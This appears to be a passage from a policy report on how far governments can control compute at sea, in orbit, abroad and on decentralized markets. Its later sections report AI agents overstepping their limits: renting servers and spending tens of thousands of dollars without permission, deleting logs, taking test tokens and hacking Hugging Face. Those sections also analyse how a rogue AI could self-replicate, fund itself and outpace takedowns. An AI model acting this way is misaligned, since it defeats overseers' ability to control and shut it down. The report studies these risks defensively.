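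Old accelerators can stay useful for a long time if someone maintains them. According to the blogger Goedecke, the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired a server with A100s, chips that Nvidia began making in 2020. Refusing to sell replacement chips would keep a fleet from staying competitive, but might therefore take a decade or more to shut it down.

### Whose companies run data centers abroad

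A government that wants faster results can act against the operator. The number of operators it can reach depends partly on their nationality. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) examines the nationality of the companies running 775 existing and planned data center projects outside the United States.

The researchers searched for projects in 193 countries and found some in 123. They began by asking an AI search tool the same question about each country, checked the results by hand, and stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024. They counted a company as an operator if it ran the data center or provided its cloud services. Because chip counts were public for few projects, they used investment, which totaled $360 billion, as a rough measure of computing capacity.

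| Operator's home country | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| China | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| The host country, if not China | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Another foreign country | 12% | Negligible | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies run fairly few of the projects, but these include many of the most expensive. Richardson and colleagues combined their result with an estimate that 54 percent of the world's computing capacity is in the United States. If American companies also run 48 percent of the 46 percent located elsewhere, the United States has a legal claim over about 76 percent of the total (0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48). For AI data centers, the same method gives 80 percent.

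The estimate of 54 percent is rough and isn't specific to AI. It treats every project without a known operator as beyond American reach, which probably makes it too low. But the data on China is poor, and American companies are less likely to run data centers there, which could make it too high. According to Epoch AI's customs-based figures, 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 percent is in China. If American companies run none of the compute in China and 56 percent of the remaining 18 percent, the United States would have a claim over about 82 percent of the total.

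Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. All five are American companies, regardless of where their machines are located.

Richardson and colleagues distinguish a legal claim from actual control. The country where a data center stands can make its own claim, so the United States would probably have to negotiate with that country's government before using an operator's nationality to regulate the site. They still think regulating by nationality could be the most far-reaching American tool for influencing AI abroad after chip export controls, partly because it applies to chips that companies have already installed.

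Moving a data center out to sea could strengthen a government's power over its own companies. An American company operating in Malaysia might tell an American court that Malaysian law forbids it to obey an order. On the high seas, the company could not cite the law of a territorial government, and only the flag state would be likely to issue a conflicting order. In orbit, there is usually no foreign flag state either, since an American company's satellites are normally on the American registry.

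### What stays behind on land

Suppose the United States orders the Delaware company that owns the barge to shut it down. If the directors refuse, a court can fine them, freeze the company's accounts and jail them for contempt, even if nobody has found the barge. The German engineer who runs the computers can stay on board for a while, but Germany can arrest him when he goes home.

The owners could sell the barge to a foreign company before the order arrived. The owners of REM Island tried this in 1964 by selling to a firm in London, but the sale didn't protect them. A genuine sale would put the barge beyond the Delaware company's control, but the new owner would have a nationality too. If the sale were a sham, the old owners would still control the barge, and a court could punish them for disobeying the order.

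Owners could instead hide behind shell companies, as some of the website operators that Ofcom fined appear to have done. This would be harder for an owner buying many accelerators, since few companies sell them in such numbers. The November rule also requires chip exporters and data centers to investigate who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. The scale of smuggling into China suggests that determined buyers often get past such checks. But a hidden owner still has to pay suppliers and hire technicians, and investigators can question them.

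The same applies to a decentralized network, since every accelerator in it has an owner with a nationality.

To escape other governments' reach, the barge's owners would have to move their families, staff and money to a country that refused to help those governments. They would then need that country's protection at least as much as the barge did.

### What a protecting state can demand

A government can shield a facility from other states by giving it a flag, keeping it on its space registry or threatening force against anyone who interferes. The operator then answers to one state instead of many, as 4chan does in the United States. That state can still shut the facility down, or withdraw its protection and let someone else do it. The third premise of the argument for escape is therefore still false.

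In return for protection, the protector could also demand money, a share of the computing capacity, copies of customers' data or the weights of any model on board. It could forbid the operator to serve the protector's enemies or critics. HavenCo's host eventually took over the business.

Even powerful companies worry about this when they build abroad. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that host governments may have legal powers to make companies disclose data or change their operations. It adds that a host could gain leverage over the United States if too much American computing depended on its territory, because moving would cost so much. A private operator with no government behind it would have much less bargaining power.

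One advantage of a barge over a data center on land is that its owner can move it and apply for another flag. This limits what a flag state can demand, at least while other registries will accept the barge. A satellite's owner has much less choice, because only a launching state can register the satellite.

Relying on a state for protection can also make an operator a target in that state's conflicts. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers in the Middle East after the United States attacked Iran. Iranian state media said Iran had targeted the one in Bahrain because it supported American military and intelligence work. Brookings concludes that no agreement with a host government can guarantee a data center's physical safety. A data center on a barge might be no safer if the barge flies the flag of a country at war.

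Other states can also put pressure on the protecting state. The Bureau of Industry and Security says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion of its new rule, and it is considering consequences that include import restrictions and tighter licensing of advanced chips. A country that sheltered a barge serving barred Chinese companies could therefore lose its own supply of accelerators.

### Protectors that are weak, bought or indifferent

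The argument so far assumes that the protecting state can control the operator and cares enough to do so, but either assumption could be wrong. Tuvalu, a Pacific island state with its own shipping registry, has an economy that produces well under $100 million a year. A barge with $300 million of accelerators would be worth several times that, and its owner could probably afford to pay a government like Tuvalu's far more than other ships do. If ministers came to depend on the payments, the operator might have more power over the state than the state had over it.

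Even without a navy, a weak state has one effective power, which is to strike a ship off its register. The operator would have to keep paying the government not to do this, and pay again after each change of government. Larger states could outbid the operator with aid or trade, and could also buy the government's consent to board the barge.

This suggests that an operator can't easily have both independence and strong protection. A state weak enough for a company to control is usually too weak to resist the United States or China, and one that could resist them could easily control the company.

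An indifferent protector is a more serious problem for the argument. A powerful government might shelter an operator because it bothered only that government's rivals, and ask for almost nothing in return. Russia seems to have treated Bogachev, the alleged botnet leader, much this way. A facility in a similar position would still depend on Russia's continued lack of interest, but it might run for many years without taking orders from anyone.

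Other governments might also decide that a small or distant facility wasn't worth a confrontation, especially if attacking it could start a war with a nuclear power. Even a government whose power grid was under attack would first have to find out where the attacks came from and conclude that force would work.

This kind of tolerance is more valuable because a fleet of chips declines slowly after it is cut off from suppliers. An operator that bought its chips legally, stored some spares and then lost its suppliers could still have most of its computing power five years later. During that time, an indifferent protecting state would not have to supply anything, and no other state would need to approve. But the operator would be safe only while every government that could stop it chose not to.

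## Whether an AI outside human control could use such compute

Pirate radio stations, seasteads and cryptocurrency mixers were all run by people, and governments mostly acted by putting pressure on those people. Some AI researchers worry that such pressure wouldn't work on an AI system that acts against its developers' wishes, copies itself onto other machines and pays for them itself. The developers could switch it off in their own data centers, but the copies would keep running for as long as they had machines that nobody could or would turn off.

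METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, described this threat in 2024 under the name rogue replication. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) summarizes it as a scenario in which an AI system could obtain computing power, copy its weights to new servers, and adapt when people tried to shut it down. Barnett points out that such a system might spread widely and still be far from able to cause large-scale harm. The worry is about a system that could both spread and cause harm on that scale.

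An AI with no wish to survive might still take extra compute to finish a job, because of how it was trained. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes how developers reward models in training for solving problems by whatever means they can find. METR found that agents routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks.

Kryś and colleagues worry that decentralized networks would reduce "shutdownability", the ability to stop people from training or running a dangerous model. They think AI agents make the problem worse. Developers of decentralized AI call it the "no off-switch" problem, and had no clear solution in 2025. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* still lists it as an open research question.

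### Agents that took compute in 2026

In May 2026, an AI agent assigned to scan a hobbyist computer network rented five large Amazon cloud servers without asking anyone. It ran up a $6,531 bill in 24 hours for work that a server costing $5 to $10 a month could have done (Cross, 2026, *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network*). Amazon reduced the charge to $1,894. In July, an OpenAI coding agent started 826 unauthorized tasks from a single prompt, used an estimated $78,000 of computing and deleted most of its logs (Cross, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs*).

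Both agents used accounts that people had given them, so somebody could have stopped them by closing the accounts. The incidents are good evidence that agents sometimes take far more compute than a task needs, but they don't show that an agent can pay for its own compute. *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task* (Dent, 2026) doesn't show this either, because the tokens the agent took were for testing software and weren't real money.

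In 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI agent did more than hack Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the agent used Modal, a commercial cloud platform, as its base. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) uses the incident to distinguish breaking in and breaking out, which have both happened, from full escape, which was still hypothetical in October. Engineers have so far limited the damage by switching the models off, according to Сизов's article on a Ukrainian news site, *Найбільшою перешкодою для розвитку ШІ є оплата обчислень* (2026).

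*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), from the nonprofit Palisade Research, describes a small open model that copied itself across four machines in a laboratory test. Сизов reports that Claude Opus 4.6 completed Palisade's test 81 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for a model released less than a year earlier.

That test didn't require the model to pay for anything. RepliBench, a set of tests from the UK's AI Security Institute, included payment, which was one of the hardest steps because renting servers usually involves an identity check. Newer models would probably do better, but a lack of compute still seems to limit even agents that people direct. In early December, the AI company Perplexity said it had fought off an autonomous hacking agent that spent two weeks trying to run leading models at its expense.

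### Surviving, growing and training a successor

How much compute a rogue AI would need depends on what it was doing. It would need almost none just to continue existing. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at about 1 terabyte, which fits on one hard drive. To do anything, a stored copy has to be run, which takes a single server with about ten accelerators.

Earning money on a large scale would take more compute. If each accelerator produces 1,000 tokens a second, as assumed earlier for the barge, 1,000 accelerators could run 20,000 copies at once, each at 50 tokens a second. There would be far fewer servers to switch off than copies, because one server can run well over a hundred copies from the same stored weights, and switching it off would stop them all.

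Barnett estimates that training a leading model would take 10,000 to 100,000 accelerators. The upper figure is probably closer for the largest runs, which Kryś and colleagues said were already drawing well above 100 megawatts in 2025. The table compares these needs with the capacity of the three settings, assuming 1.4 kilowatts per accelerator.

| Aim | Accelerators | Power | At sea | In orbit | On decentralized markets |
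|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep one copy running | About 10 | 14 kW | One node the size of Ocean-3 | One AI1 satellite | One provider with a large server |
| Earn money with thousands of copies | About 1,000 | 1.4 MW | Four of Panthalassa's planned 400 kW nodes | 12 AI1 satellites | More than twice the hardware that trained Covenant-72B |
| Train a leading model | 10,000–100,000 | 14–140 MW | One to ten barges like Del Complex's | 117 to 1,170 AI1 satellites, with much faster links | About 20 to 230 times the hardware that trained Covenant-72B |

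Most of the hardware planned for sea and orbit doesn't exist yet. For now, only the decentralized markets could keep a large model running, and none of the three could train a leading one.

Money would also limit what a rogue AI could do. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, study AI systems that pay for their own operation. Such an agent breaks even if

E[R] ≥ C

where E[R] is its expected revenue over some period and C is everything it spends, including servers, tools, transaction fees and failed attempts. In one of their examples, an agent published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. At an assumed rent of $3 an hour per accelerator, a server with eight of them costs about $4,000 a week, so the blog would have paid 5 percent of the rent. Qu and colleagues also mention a smaller model that costs about $1 an hour to run, or $168 a week. The blog's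 income would just cover that.

They acknowledge that there is little evidence of agents supporting themselves for long. On a benchmark of freelance jobs, leading agents completed only 2.5 percent to a professional standard, but that result is from 2025 and agents have improved a lot since. An agent might also get lucky. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) describes a chatbot, Terminal of Truths, whose promotion of a joke cryptocurrency raised the value of its holdings to over $1 million. If sold at that value, the holdings would pay to rent the eight-accelerator server for nearly five years, but renting 1,000 accelerators would cost about $26 million a year.

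The estimate for training is the least certain. Barnett cites studies finding that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At those rates, a model that takes 100,000 accelerators to train today would take only 1,000 in somewhere between one and a little over four years. Leading models would be much stronger by then, so the successor might pose less of a threat than it would today. But Barnett warns that a model able to automate AI research could make rapid progress on algorithms just by running. In that case, enough compute to run many copies might eventually be enough to produce a stronger successor.

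### How an AI tenant differs from a human one

Courts can jail the barge's owners and staff, but an AI has no body to arrest and no home country. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) suggests that a rogue AI might be impossible to deter or threaten. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) says the usual methods of threat analysis assume that adversaries have human motives and work at human speed, though it warns against thinking of AI systems as people.

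Courts now hold developers or operators responsible for what AI software does. Qu and colleagues expect this to become harder when a system has copied and modified itself for a long time, because its behavior may have little to do with what its developers wrote. They suggest letting courts freeze or seize an agent's funds, while keeping the people who enabled or profited from it liable.

An AI's lack of legal status is also a weakness. An AI can't own a server, and it can't sue a company that deletes it. A hosting company normally needs no warrant to delete a program from its own machines, and the AI, unlike the crew of an unflagged barge, would have no home state to complain on its behalf.

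A running copy of an AI stops as soon as the power goes off or the rent is overdue, whereas a human fugitive can live for years on very little. However, somebody can start the AI again. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) says that anyone with a little money can revive a bankrupt self-funding agent on decentralized infrastructure.

Holding cryptocurrency wouldn't make an AI independent. Most automated payments of this kind use stablecoins, which are tokens tied to the value of the dollar. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* notes that the main issuers, Circle and Tether, freeze tokens when sanctions require it. It also says a wallet doesn't make an agent autonomous, because whoever runs the agent's servers can still shut them down.

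Hardware also needs repairs, and until robots can do them, an AI would need people. Qu and colleagues mention a website where agents can already hire humans for physical tasks, but governments could pressure the people an AI hired. Repairs would be least urgent on satellites and sealed wave-powered nodes, since even a fleet that nobody repaired could keep most of its chips working for five years.

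A rogue AI would also have to avoid being removed by the owner of its machines. The protection of a flag belongs to the barge's owner, who would normally want to remove a program that had taken over the accelerators. The owner could ask the flag state for help or invite a navy aboard. The barge would therefore be a refuge only if its owner didn't know about the AI or wanted it there, and an owner who wanted it there could be pressured in all the usual ways.

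### Why one missed copy might matter

People who take this threat seriously can reply that the AI wouldn't need a barge or any other large site, because it could survive on a few scattered servers. Barnett argues that nobody can reliably verify that every copy of a model is gone. Ordinary training leaves copies on many chips and saved versions from earlier stages. Once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to monitor every cluster able to run it, including very small ones, which is much harder than watching for large training runs.

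Suppose 100 copies are running and the authorities have a 95 percent chance of finding each one. If the outcomes are independent, the probability of finding them all is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 percent. In practice they wouldn't be independent, because copies of one model would tend to make the same mistakes, so a method that found one copy might find nearly all of them.

A surviving copy is also much less dangerous if it can't spread. Qu and colleagues express this as a race, in which the AI persists if

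λ_spawn > λ_takedown

where λ_spawn is the rate at which new copies start running and λ_takedown is the rate at which people shut copies down. A government could therefore contain an AI without finding the last copy, as long as it kept shutting copies down faster than new ones appeared. It might have to keep this up for years, and a stored copy could start the race again.

Containment might also be extremely damaging. Barnett cites a RAND report that discusses shutting down the global internet and setting off electromagnetic pulses high in the atmosphere to disable electronics on the ground. Even these measures might fail, since some data centers are shielded against such pulses. A government would try them only if it thought the alternative was a catastrophe.

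Of the three settings, decentralized markets raise the most concern that an AI outside human control could use their compute, because no single order can close them all. But these markets are small, and governments could pressure providers to leave them.

### Why ordinary data centers would probably serve better

The best argument against worrying much about exotic sites is that a rogue AI would have little reason to use them. The 1,000 accelerators in the table would be about 0.005 percent of the world's total at the end of 2025. An AI that could rent or steal compute would find far more of it on land, at lower prices and with better connections. There would be only a handful of barges full of accelerators or constellations of large satellites in the world, each with a known owner, and governments could watch all of them.

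Сизов reports that Matthew Gray, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Barnett also works, thinks unauthorized copying may be most plausible inside AI companies. These companies already have huge clusters set up to run their models. They are also among the very few places with 100,000 accelerators wired together, so an AI trying to train a successor would have good reason to stay there.

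The 2026 incidents fit this argument, since the agents used ordinary commercial services. However, there was almost no AI compute at sea or in orbit for them to use, so the incidents are weak evidence of what an agent would do if there were. Ordinary data centers are also easy to shut down once somebody discovers the problem, so a rogue AI might start on land and benefit from a harder-to-reach site after people had begun looking for it.

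At that stage, a government that refused to cooperate with the search would help the AI most. A data center on that government's soil would provide this protection as well as a barge would and be much easier to supply and repair, so putting the computers at sea seems to add very little.

Data centers in orbit could add more risk, because an operator might lose control of its own satellites. A technician can disconnect a server on land, and a barge's crew can turn off its generators, but nobody can reach a satellite by hand. If software running on the accelerators could interfere with commands from the ground, the company might be unable to obey a shutdown order. Other governments could then respond only with jamming or weapons. Operators could greatly reduce this risk by keeping the system that controls the satellite and its power supply separate from the computers that run AI models. A licensing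 agency could require this separation before launch, when it would be much easier to do, but none of the reported conditions on SpaceX's license for a million satellites addresses it.
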